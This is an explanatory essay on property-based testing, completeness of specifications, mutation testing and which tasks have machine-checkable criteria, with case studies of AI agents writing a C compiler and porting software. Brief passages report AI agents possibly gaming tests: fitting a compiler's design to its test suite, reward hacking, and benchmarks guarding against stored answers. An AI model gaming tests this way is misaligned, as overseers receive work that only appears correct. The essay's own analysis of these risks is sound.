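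Hughes concludes that model comparisons, together with invariants, are probably the best use of limited time, and that metamorphic relations are a good alternative when a model takes a lot of work to write. His evidence comes from one small data structure, with faults he chose himself and a model that takes a line or two per operation. The ranking could easily change for a program whose model takes months to write.

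### What working programmers use

Goldstein and colleagues conducted 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial technology firm that uses property-based testing heavily. Participants who reported their experience had used the method for a median of six years. The interviewers, who research property-based testing, looked for critics but found only two, so the study mostly describes how the method works for people who already like it.

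These programmers relied on a few kinds of test. In 17 of the 30 interviews, they described comparing the code with a reference implementation or a model. Round trips came up in 11, as did other textbook properties such as commutativity and the ordering of a search tree. In seven, they described tests that only checked for a crash or another catastrophic failure. They usually used property-based testing because they had noticed an obvious property, and rarely chose the method first and then looked for one.

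They found several things hard:

- In 16 interviews, writing specifications had slowed them down. One programmer described a server whose "nuanced behavior" did not fit logical properties, and others had trouble with hidden state and with code that depends on the outside world.
- Many disliked writing generators by hand. In 19 interviews they used generators that a tool had derived from the types of the data, but that tool cannot handle complicated preconditions.
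- Programmers in 11 interviews admitted that they did not think hard enough about whether a passing test had tested much. Some stopped improving a property once it had caught a couple of faults. In seven interviews they had checked their tests by planting faults on purpose, as Hughes did, which is called *mutation testing*.

Properties had benefits besides finding faults. In 12 interviews the programmers valued them as documentation. Each test run checks a property again, whereas a comment can go out of date unnoticed. In 18 interviews they talked about the value of properties in code review, where a property can state briefly what a piece of code does. One programmer dreaded reviewing 10,000 lines of tests and found that a short property gave much more confidence. Reviewers sometimes asked for properties when a change arrived without any. But not everyone found properties easier to read,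 and some preferred example tests because they show a concrete input and output.

Evidence from open-source software supports this. De Oliveira and colleagues classified a random sample of 367 property-based tests from 244 Python projects that use Hypothesis. About 30% compared the result with a trusted implementation or calculation, 17% checked that something stayed unchanged, 16% checked an answer that is easier to verify than to compute, and 14% were round trips. None tested that repeating an operation changes nothing, although tutorials often use that property. The two people classifying the tests agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences, so the exact shares are uncertain.

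When programmers set the number of test inputs themselves, they most often chose 10 instead of the default 100, which makes rare faults much easier to miss.

A tester who recognises the right family still has to write the test. Hypothesis's Ghostwriter tool fills in test templates for several of these families, but when De Oliveira and colleagues tried it on 203 tests of kinds it supports in principle, it could fully generate only 37.

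### Where the reference comes from

Comparison with a reference is the most common pattern in both studies, but someone has to supply the reference. Four large industrial projects got theirs from very different sources.

AUTOSAR is an industry standard for the software inside vehicles, and many suppliers implement it. In theory a manufacturer can combine parts from different suppliers, but Volvo found that they often did not work together. *Testing AUTOSAR software with QuickCheck* (2015) describes how a team working for Volvo Cars turned more than 3,000 pages of the standard into QuickCheck models. Tests generated from these models exposed over 200 issues. By Pierce's count, more than 100 of these were inconsistencies in the standard itself.

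According to Hughes's slides, *Certifying your car with Erlang*, the model was "essentially an implementation of AUTOSAR", so it could be wrong too. When it disagreed with a supplier's code, the team read the standard and, if that did not settle it, asked Volvo. One clause stated that a module "shall optionally call" a function "once" when a timer runs out. Testing could not determine whether "once" meant once per expiry or once each time the car starts, or what "optionally" permitted.

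Faults that suppliers had not yet fixed also made testing harder, because shrinking tends to reduce many different failures to the same common fault, which then hides the others. The team added switches that made the model imitate known faults, so that the tests could find new ones.

Dropbox syncs files across several computers. Hughes, Pierce and colleagues had no written specification to test it against, so in *Mysteries of Dropbox* they wrote their own model of how such a service should handle a single file. Their tests read, wrote and deleted the file on several virtual machines. If two machines changed it at the same time, one version was supposed to stay in the original file and the other to be saved in a separate conflict file.

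The testers could not see when Dropbox sent data to or from its server, so a simple comparison with the model would not work. Their program instead tracked every state the system might be in. Before each observation, it considered all the uploads and downloads that could have happened, and after the observation, it discarded the states that did not match it. The test failed if no possible state remained.

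The first failures exposed two behaviors that the model didn't include. Dropbox created no conflict file when two machines independently wrote the same text, and it kept the edit when one machine deleted a file while another edited it. Hughes and colleagues judged both to be sensible design decisions and added them to the model. They did not judge the later discrepancies to be sensible. A deleted file could come back. In the worst case, one machine's change never reached the others, and a later edit elsewhere could silently overwrite it.

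Dropbox reproduced the problems and began developing fixes. It did not believe they had occurred outside the lab, because data loss required a local edit within the same second as a remote change and a new file of exactly the same size. Tests with the same model found lost changes in ownCloud, an open-source alternative, while Google Drive behaved as expected. The standard for correct behaviour came partly from the testers' expectations and partly from how Dropbox behaved, and each time a result was unexpected, people had to decide whether to correct the model or report a fault.

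Amazon's engineers wrote their own reference models to test ShardStore, a new system that stores customers' data on disks for the S3 cloud service. ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of code when Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) described it in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, and the models had about 1% as much. One model uses a simple hash table, much like a Python dictionary, in place of a complicated tree structure on disk. The tests run the same random sequences of operations on both and check that they still hold the same values under the same keys.

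Disks fail and computers crash, so the tests could not always require strict equality. The team extended the model to specify which recent changes a crash may lose. After a simulated disk error, the system may return no data but never the wrong data. Shrinking reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations, including one crash. The whole effort, which also used other tools to check concurrent operations, kept 16 issues from reaching customers.

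The engineers wrote the models in the same programming language as the product and also used them in other tests as stand-ins for real components. Adding a feature therefore often meant updating the model, which helped keep it current. However, the team had no oracle for tests that fill up the disk. They could not easily calculate how much space the system should need, so they could not tell a leak from an ordinary shortage.

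The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, tested it against a reference model that they also checked by proof. Applications use Cedar to decide whether a user may do something, and it allows the action only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a readable model written in Lean, a language that also supports machine-checked proofs. The model has about 1,700 lines, compared with about 15,700 in the product, though the product includes parts that the model does not cover. The team proved several properties of the model, including that a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one, and then compared the model with the product on millions of generated inputs.

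The random tests found 21 faults in total:

| Kind of test | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the Lean model | 10 |
| Round trips through the parser and formatter | 8 |
| Rules that pass Cedar's checker cause no type errors | 3 |
| Random bytes must not crash the parser | 0 |

The parser, which reads the text of the rules, had no Lean model, and Disselkoen and colleagues were unsure what they could prove about one. A round-trip test needs no model, because it only prints a rule, reads it back and checks that the rule is unchanged. The proofs led the team to four more faults in the checker's design, including one that could have made it run forever and would have been hard to find by testing. However, the proofs apply only to the Lean model, so the evidence that the product behaves like the model comes from the random tests.

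## How much a set of properties leaves open

The faulty sorting function that loses duplicates passes a test for ascending order, and so does a function that returns an empty list every time. The test needs a second property: the output must be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements the same number of times. Python's `Counter` counts how often each element occurs:

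```python
from collections import Counter

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(list(xs))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

For whole numbers, these two properties leave exactly one acceptable output. The table shows what weaker sets of properties allow for one input.

| Properties | Outputs allowed for `[3, 3, 1]` |
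|---|---|
| Ascending order | `[1, 3, 3]`, `[]`, `[5, 8]` and infinitely many others |
| Ascending order, same distinct elements | `[1, 3, 3]`, `[1, 3]`, `[1, 1, 3]` and infinitely many others |
| Ascending order, permutation | `[1, 3, 3]` |

The properties in the middle row are the ones in the opening example of the Hypothesis documentation. That example compares `set(lst)` with `set(result)`, so the function that loses duplicates passes.

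Even the stronger test depends on a small detail. It passes `list(xs)`, a copy of the input, to the function. If it passed `xs` itself, this function would satisfy both properties:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    items.clear()
    return items
```

The function empties the list it receives and returns it, so the test would compare an empty list with itself.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is *sound* if it accepts every program that does what the user wants, and *complete* if it rejects every program that doesn't. Let W be the set of input-output pairs that the user would accept, and S the set that the properties accept. For properties that check one call at a time, soundness means W ⊆ S, completeness means S ⊆ W, and both together mean S = W.

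The ascending-order property alone is sound but incomplete. The Hypothesis example, read literally, is neither sound nor complete. Its generator draws floating-point numbers, which by default include NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as infinity minus infinity. Any comparison `a <= b` is false if either side is NaN, so no arrangement of 0 and NaN counts as ascending, and the test rejects every sorting function. Excluding NaN from the generator fixes this.

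Whether a property is sound depends on what the user wants. The test in the previous section reversed the list of addresses given to a delivery planner and required a round of the same length. This is sound if the user wants the shortest round, but if any round within ten per cent of the shortest will do, the test may reject a good planner. A user who sorts deliveries by time may or may not care whether deliveries at the same time keep their original order. A test for the original order is unsound if the user doesn't care about it, but needed for completeness if they do.

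People usually notice an unsound property, because a correct program fails the test and somebody investigates. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) includes instructions for a testing agent that list a typical cause of these false alarms, which is that the tester assumed a mathematical property nobody claimed the code had. When a set of properties is incomplete, no such failure reveals the gap. Unsound properties can also do lasting damage when a coding agent works until the tests pass, because it may change a correct program to satisfy a mistaken test.

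### "Remove duplicates" and "common elements"

Sorting is unusual in that almost everybody agrees what it means. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example that people may read differently: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, one user might want to keep one copy of each number and get `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Another might want to drop every number that appears more than once and get `[1, 3, 4]`. A language model typically writes code that keeps one copy, which looks right to anybody who hasn't thought of the other reading.

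Lahiri writes a postcondition for the user who wants `[1, 3, 4]`. It requires that a number be in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. This rejects the typical code, because 2 occurs twice in the input. But the postcondition is also incomplete, because it accepts `[4, 3, 1, 1]`, which has the wrong order and a duplicate.

Lahiri's other example is a function that finds the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 wrote the specification in Dafny, a language that supports machine-checked proofs. In Python it would look like this:

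```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

Everything in the result must be in both lists, and nothing may appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". However, an empty list satisfies it for any two inputs, because a statement about every element of an empty list is true by default. The specification says that whatever is in the result must be common to both lists, but not that whatever is common must be in the result. One more line supplies the missing half:

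```python
assert all(x in result for x in a if x in b)
```

An automatic check found the gap. According to Lahiri, the same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed. Expert reading is therefore not a reliable test of completeness, even for a two-line specification.

### Measuring strength by altering outputs

The automatic check uses a few inputs with known correct outputs and doesn't require an implementation. A specification is sound with respect to these examples if it accepts all of them. To estimate completeness, the checker alters each output and counts how many altered outputs the specification rejects.

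Take the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, whose common elements are `[2, 3]`. Here are four possible alterations:

| Altered output | Original specification | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| `[2, 3, 5]` | rejects | rejects |
| `[2, 2, 3]` | rejects | rejects |
| `[2]` | accepts | rejects |
| `[]` | accepts | rejects |

The original specification scores 50% and the corrected one 100%, but the score depends heavily on the choice of alterations. If every alteration had only added elements, the original specification would have scored 100% too. Lahiri therefore wants alterations to resemble the mistakes that people and AI models actually make, which is hard to arrange. The alteration `[3, 2]` poses a different problem, because both versions accept it and it is a mistake only if the user cares about order.

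*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) applies the idea to complete property-based tests. A wrapper around the function under test spoils its output, for instance by dropping an element, and the test runs again. The test's *property mutation score* is the share of spoiled versions that make it fail. The score is meaningful only for a sound test, since a test that rejects correct outputs will also reject spoiled ones. Braquehais (2017) built a similar measurement into FitSpec, a Haskell tool that helps programmers find where a set of properties is incomplete and which properties are redundant.

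None of these scores measures whether the specification is the intended one. If somebody writes thorough properties and examples for both readings of "remove duplicates", each set of properties can score 100% against its own examples, although the two sets describe different programs. If one AI model misreads a request and then writes the code, the properties and the examples, all three may agree. Lahiri says that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. Tools can at most make the user's judgement easier to obtain, for example by offering sample tests to approve or reject.

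Proving a set of properties also leaves open any behavior they don't cover. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library with proven security properties can still return a wrong answer if none of those properties concerns the answer.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* alters the program instead of its output. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing `>` with `<`, and runs the tests on the altered program, called a *mutant*. The tests *kill* the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise the mutant *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

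Here is a correct sorting function, which repeats the round of swaps often enough:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    result = list(items)
    for _ in range(len(result)):
        for i in range(len(result) - 1):
            if result[i] > result[i + 1]:
                result[i], result[i + 1] = result[i + 1], result[i]
    return result
```

The table shows how four mutants fare against the ascending-order property, and against that property together with the permutation property.

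| Change to the code | Effect | Order only | Order and permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | sorts downwards | killed | killed |
| `len(result) - 1` becomes `len(result) - 2` | ignores the last element | killed | killed |
| The swap copies the smaller number over the larger one | `[3, 1]` becomes `[1, 1]` | survives | killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` | swaps equal numbers | survives | survives |

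The mutant that copies numbers always produces an ascending list, so its survival is evidence that a property is missing. The mutant that swaps equal numbers returns the same output as the original for every list of integers. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant*, and no sound test can kill it. A fair score leaves out equivalent mutants. Here, the order property alone kills two of the three remaining mutants, and both properties together kill all three. A person often has to inspect a surviving mutant to decide whether it is equivalent.

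*Code coverage* is the share of the code that the tests run. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, rejects it as a measure because higher coverage does not always mean that tests find more faults. A test can run a line without checking what the line does. Kim describes tests of an AI compiler in which the coverage of properties written by a language model was misleading because most of it came from error handling.

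Researchers at Facebook generated more than 15,000 mutants, modelled on common Java mistakes and on changes that had caused trouble at the company. *Actionable Mutation Testing at Scale* (2020) reports that more than half survived a rigorous set of tests. Of the 26 developers who were shown mutants, all but two agreed that the mutant they saw exposed a lack of testing in principle, but only about half would have acted on it.

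How well a mutation score predicts the detection of real faults depends on two assumptions, which *Teralizer* (2025) describes. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that real faults are small deviations from a correct program. The *coupling effect* is that tests which detect simple faults also detect more complicated ones. Both are plausible for a wrong comparison sign but much less so for a forgotten feature, because a tool can only alter code that exists. If the delivery planner ignores opening hours, it has no line about opening hours to mutate, so its tests can kill every mutant without revealing the omission. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, considers the unwritten test the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before code. A missing test leaves the program underspecified, and the programmer may not realise it.

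A mutation score also depends on which mutants count as faults. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) judges mutants against a chosen property and excludes those that can never violate it. This rule excludes the mutant that copies numbers when the chosen property is order, so the order property gets a perfect score. Etna's developers likewise plant faults by hand and make sure that each one violates the specification. This is a sensible way to test whether a generator produces the right inputs, but it takes the properties as given, so it cannot reveal that one is missing.

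### A study of 426 Python programs

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how well property-based tests kill mutants. Ravi and Coblenz collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis, formally defined 12 categories of property-based test, and used static analysis to sort the tests into them. They also ran mutation testing on the existing tests in 40 of the projects.

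The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average *unit test*, which tests one small part of a program and is usually an example test. This comparison does not account for the work or computing time each kind of test took. A property-based test also runs its code many times, and programmers may write properties for the functions with the most code to mutate, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

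Ravi and Coblenz found that three kinds of property were over 19 times more effective at finding mutants than the other kinds: those that check for exceptions (the errors a program raises when something goes wrong), whether an element is in a collection, and the type of a result.

This is surprising, because checking that a result is a number does very little to establish that it is the right number. In Hughes's experiment with search trees, comparisons with a model found the planted faults fastest. The two results may not conflict. Hughes planted faults that gave wrong answers and tried every property on the same code, whereas Ravi and Coblenz compared tests that different people had written for different functions. Many automatic mutations probably make a program crash or return something of the wrong type, which even a weak property will detect. These results don't show that a type check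 can replace a comparison with a trusted implementation.

Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of random inputs. Of the mutants that the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. A 7% chance of exposing the mutant with each input would give about the same result, so most of these mutants were easy to trigger. This is somewhat reassuring for programmers who set the number of inputs to 10 or 20, but the figure excludes mutants that no test found. In April 2026 the developers of Hypothesis released a much larger collection, with the code and runtime behaviour of 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories, which should allow others to check such results.

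### Accepting FizzBuzz without reading it

In March 2026 the programmer Peter Lavigne tried to find out whether properties and mutation testing could together replace reading the code. His reason, quoted in Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026), was that he wondered what it would take to use unreviewed AI-generated code in production. Lavigne distinguishes *reviewing* code, which means reading it line by line, from *verifying* it, which means using review, machine-enforced constraints, or both to confirm that it is correct. The experiment moved him from thinking he must always review AI-generated code to thinking he must always verify it.

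The task was FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's exercise. Given a number, the program returns "Fizz" for a multiple of 3, "Buzz" for a multiple of 5, "FizzBuzz" for a multiple of both, and otherwise the number itself. As *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026) describes the experiment, a coding agent wrote a solution and then checked it repeatedly against constraints set in advance. The code had to pass property-based tests, survive a check for hidden side effects such as writing files, and leave no mutants alive. One of the properties amounts to this:

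```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=1))
def test_multiples_of_15(k):
    assert fizzbuzz(15 * k) == "FizzBuzz"
```

Lavigne trusted the tests and used surviving mutants to find code that the tests did not constrain. Programmers normally use mutation testing to find weaknesses in the tests for trusted code. If the agent had added a special case for the number 7,919 and the tests never used that number, a mutant that changed the special case would survive and expose it.

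The blog post *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It* (choutos, 2026) recommends a very similar set of constraints and concludes that if the tests are strong and kill every mutant, code that passes them must do exactly what they describe and nothing more. This holds only if the properties are complete, which the mutation score does not establish. For example, a function whose whole body is `return sorted(set(items))` passes tests that check for ascending order and the same distinct elements. The function is so short that almost any change breaks it, so the tests can kill every mutant even though the function loses duplicates.

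Four properties are enough to specify FizzBuzz completely: one for multiples of 15, one for other multiples of 3, one for other multiples of 5, and one for everything else. Each positive number falls under exactly one property, which gives the full answer for that number. But these four properties are the program itself, written in a slightly different form. Most programs, even one that calculates the discount on a shopping basket, do not come with such a list of cases.

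Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News objected mainly that the task was too small. One called FizzBuzz "extremely misleading" as a stand-in for unreviewed code, since it is self-contained and has practically no complexity. This commenter wrote that the hard questions in a larger program are whether the code can grow as its owners need and whether it is fast enough. Others asked who would write the tests, or pointed out that a ban on side effects excludes much of what software is for. For example, a program that takes orders has to write them to a database.

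These objections are right about how far the result generalises. The experiment shows that the method can work when a complete specification is short and the code depends on nothing outside itself, but it provides no evidence about larger software. In July 2026, the software author Robert C. Martin described a similar approach to his own work, with mutation testing as one of many constraints on code he no longer read. He gave no measurements, and according to Seemann, he had retreated from part of the approach by October.

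Lavigne says that setting up the constraints currently takes more effort than reading the code would, and he presents the experiment as a baseline that better agents and tools can improve on. Mutation testing also adds computing time. If a program has 10,000 mutants and its tests take one minute, running all the tests on every mutant takes almost a week on one machine. Tools can shorten this by running only the tests that reach the altered line.

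## Which tasks have success criteria a machine can check

FizzBuzz was easy to check because four short properties determine every answer. A machine can also check most of what users need from a much larger program, such as a C compiler, which translates C programs into processor instructions and can run to 100,000 lines. But no machine can check whether someone has followed the instruction "make onboarding feel simpler", which the engineering-software company Flexcompute gives as an example of a request with no defined result.

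A *machine-checkable criterion* is a success criterion that a computer can evaluate without human judgement. Whether a task has one depends mostly on five conditions.

### Five conditions

A machine can check whether a task succeeded only if people decide what the software should do before the work starts. For a C compiler, the language standard and decades of existing C code determine nearly all of this. For an onboarding flow, people often discover what they want by trying a version and disliking it. Deciding beforehand matters most when an agent works unattended. Hughes and his colleagues twice changed their model of Dropbox after a test failed. Their tests were still useful because people were there to decide whether the model or the product was wrong.

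The task also needs a reference or rule for judging any output, including outputs that nobody foresaw. Two correct compilers usually produce different instructions from the same C program, so a test can run both compiled programs and compare what they print instead of comparing the instructions. The test programs must avoid operations whose results the C standard leaves undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, because two correct compilers may produce different results for them.

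The test has to observe the relevant behaviour. Printed output is easy to capture, but a lot of system software is hard to observe. Dropbox's uploads, for example, were invisible to its testers. Sometimes the behaviour is visible but nobody records it. Flexcompute mentions tests that keep passing while the software's response time doubles.

Machine checking also requires realistic inputs. Compiler developers can use the enormous amount of open-source C code, whose correct behaviour is mostly known. Realistic inputs are harder to get for live services. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) notes that users of these services often rely on quirks that the test suite does not cover.

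Finally, checking has to be fast enough to repeat, since an agent may check its work after every change. Compiling and running a small C program takes a fraction of a second. By contrast, Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anybody can propose in a moment but which would take years to evaluate.

### Lehman's three types of program

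In 1980 Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided programs into three types. He wanted to explain why most software never stops changing, but his division also bears on what a machine can check. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises it with his examples:

- A specification completely defines what an *S-program* does. One example is the eight queens puzzle, in which the program must place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.
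- A *P-program* solves a problem that people can state precisely but that the program can only solve approximately. The rules of chess define the best move in any position, but finding it would require a search through far too many possible games.
- An *E-program* mechanises a human activity and becomes part of the world it serves. Lehman's examples include operating systems, inventory management and stock trading.

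Even stating the problem for an E-program takes opinion and judgement, and the answer changes as people use the program. Lehman and Ramil write in *Software Evolution* (2003) that developing, installing and using a system changes both the application and its surroundings. For example, a firm with a good delivery planner might start promising customers a one-hour window, which the planner then has to meet.

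S-programs satisfy the first two conditions by definition, but the other types also have some properties that a machine can check. For a chess program, a computer can check that each move is legal and can play thousands of games to measure whether a new version wins more often, even though nobody can check that a move is the best one. An operating system is an E-program, but a machine can check whether it returns stored bytes unchanged.

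Lehman partly anticipated this. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (Colyer, 2020) reports his claim that developers can always go on dividing a P- or E-program until each module could be an S-program. This is plausible for the delivery planner, which needs modules to read addresses, calculate distances and search for a short route. But somebody has to choose the modules and write their specifications, and they can leave out opening hours even if every module meets its specification. Lehman accepted that a proven E-program might still be "formally correct but useless".

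The types therefore seem to fit individual questions about a program better than whole programs. A program's type can also change with the task. Inventory software is an E-program for the people who design it, but a programmer who has to reproduce its current behaviour in another language is writing something close to an S-program, because the old version determines the right answers.

### From proofs to product decisions

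The table orders some common tasks roughly by how much of the result a machine can check.

| Task | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from earlier ones | Whether the theorem is the one they wanted |
| Decoder or compiler | Results agree with a standard or another implementation | Whether the code is easy to maintain |
| Port of an existing program | Old and new versions behave alike | Which old faults to keep |
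| Speed optimisation | Running time on chosen inputs, with unchanged results | Which inputs are typical |
| User interface | Buttons work and text fits the screen | Whether people find it clear |
| Product decision | Very little before release | Whether the product is worth building |

A proof checker can verify whether any attempted proof is valid, but a program usually needs proofs of several specifications. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write programs and proofs in Lean, gives credit only if the agent proves every specification. Easy specifications could inflate a partial score, and a missing proof of a specification may mean that the program violates it.

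Proof also rarely covers a whole product. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code developed in Lean under a developer's supervision, and argues that there is essentially no need to test or even examine the verified code. But compilers like Axon also contain unverified code, and their specifications may be wrong. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) therefore presents a system to find and repair the remaining faults. Rinard also looked for *reward hacking* in the compiler and the repairs, and found no evidence of it. Reward hacking here would mean that the agent had satisfied the small set of benchmark programs used in development without writing a generally correct compiler.

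A *codec* compresses data and restores it. If the restored data must match the original exactly, a round-trip test on every input shows whether the codec is correct. A codec that does nothing also passes, so the test has to measure the compressed size as well. For video, the major standards specify exactly which picture a decoder must produce from a compressed file, but they let the encoder choose which details to discard. A computer can compare the output of two decoders bit by bit, but the quality of an encoder depends partly on what viewers notice.

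Speed is measured as a number, so an agent can tell which of two correct programs is better. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, has used such scores to produce mathematical and operational improvements. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. Measuring software is harder, because running times vary and depend on the input. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would also be fast, so the agent has to check that a faster program still gives the same results.

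Machines can check much of a user interface. Flexcompute describes an engineer who connected Claude to a tool that operates a web browser and another that reports errors. The agent tested and corrected its own code, and the software worked after ninety minutes. Neither tool could have determined which of two working layouts was clearer. This is less of a problem when the task is to copy an existing product, because many design choices can be checked against the original. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 20 long programming tasks in the *SWE-Marathon* benchmark (2026) are such clones.

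A company can also measure a product decision after release, for instance by counting how many new customers finish signing up. That takes weeks and real customers, and the number may rise for a bad reason, such as a page that hides the price. Flexcompute recommends exploring such questions with agents and using what they produce as material for a specification.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

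Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes an experiment with a task near the top of the table. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. They had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

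Nobody supervised the individual steps, and no agent managed the others. Each agent took a copy of the code, wrote a small text file to claim a task, finished the task, merged its changes with the other agents' and then started again in a new session.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other parts of the agents' environment. He thought the verifier had to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistake. Because Claude would spend hours running tests, he included a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, which made newly broken tests easy to recognise. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered all the tests.

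This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could fix a different failure. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established C compiler. Files compiled by GCC and by Claude's compiler can be combined in one kernel, which makes this search possible:

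1. Choose most of the kernel's files at random and compile them with GCC. Compile the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. Combine the files and see whether the kernel works.
3. If it works, the fault is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
4. If it fails, switch some of those files to GCC and try again.

If one file out of 1,000 causes the failure and each attempt halves the number of possible files, about ten attempts will find it. Because the agents started with different random selections, they found different faults and could work in parallel again. Carlini used delta debugging, the technique behind shrinking, to find pairs of files that failed only when Claude's compiler had compiled both.

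The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from GCC. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project, so real programs were evidently a harder test than the suites.

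### What the 99% did not include

Carlini reports that even with all its optimisations turned on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with all optimisations turned off. He considered the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near expert quality. New features and fixes often broke things that had worked, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. He "tried (hard!)" to fix the compiler's limitations, but several remained.

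The code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles this stage instead. The demonstration also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, read the compiler's source code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thought the reported bugs confirmed this.

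John Regehr's *Claude C Compiler* records faults in which the compiler silently produces a program that gives wrong answers. One involved converting a 32-bit integer to 64 bits. A computer stores −1 in 32 bits as 32 ones, and the conversion should fill the 32 new places with ones to keep the value at −1. The faulty compiler could fill them with zeros, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. The program doesn't crash, so the error shows up only if a test uses a negative number in the right kind of expression.

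These weaknesses have different causes, and better tests could have prevented only some of them. A machine can check for the conversion fault by comparing the compiler with GCC, but the tests lacked a program that would expose it. Speed and the 32-kilobyte limit are also checkable, and Carlini had assigned an agent to make the compiled code efficient, but the agents failed to reach these measurable goals. Only the quality of the source code lacked a good automatic criterion.

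### Later experiments

SWE-Marathon, published in June 2026, turned a similar compiler project into a benchmark task with stricter rules. The compiler must behave like GCC on about 900 programs, some of which the agent cannot see while it works. This makes it harder to succeed by fitting the code to the visible tests. The benchmark also checks that the submission is not GCC under another name or a table of stored answers. A related task asks for a tool that helps programmers edit Java code. Its answers must match those of an established tool on 1,007 real source files, apart from some unimportant differences, such as how each tool writes file locations.

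MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, extends the approach to 25 existing programs. An agent has to rebuild each program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the mid-2026 results with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. According to the announcement that Clark (2026) quotes, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

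Companies have also used agents to port software that people depend on. GitHub ported the program that runs its Copilot agents to Rust, producing 800,000 lines of code. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work of porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

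The Bun port took 11 days and cost $165,000 before Sumner merged it into the main version of the code. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that by 27 July the project had gone 11 weeks without a release, and the number of open pull requests from its automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. This is weak evidence of poor quality, because a pull request may be an improvement and a delay may be ordinary caution. But it suggests that a merged port can still be some way from a finished product.

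Anthropic's port of the service that connects customers' software to Claude is a clearer case. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. Showing that it behaved like the old version was harder, even though the old version was still running. Teams of agents used the old version as a reference to find and fix differences. A reference satisfies only one of the five conditions, and covering everything customers do with a live service can be much harder.

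### Does ease of checking determine what AI learns?

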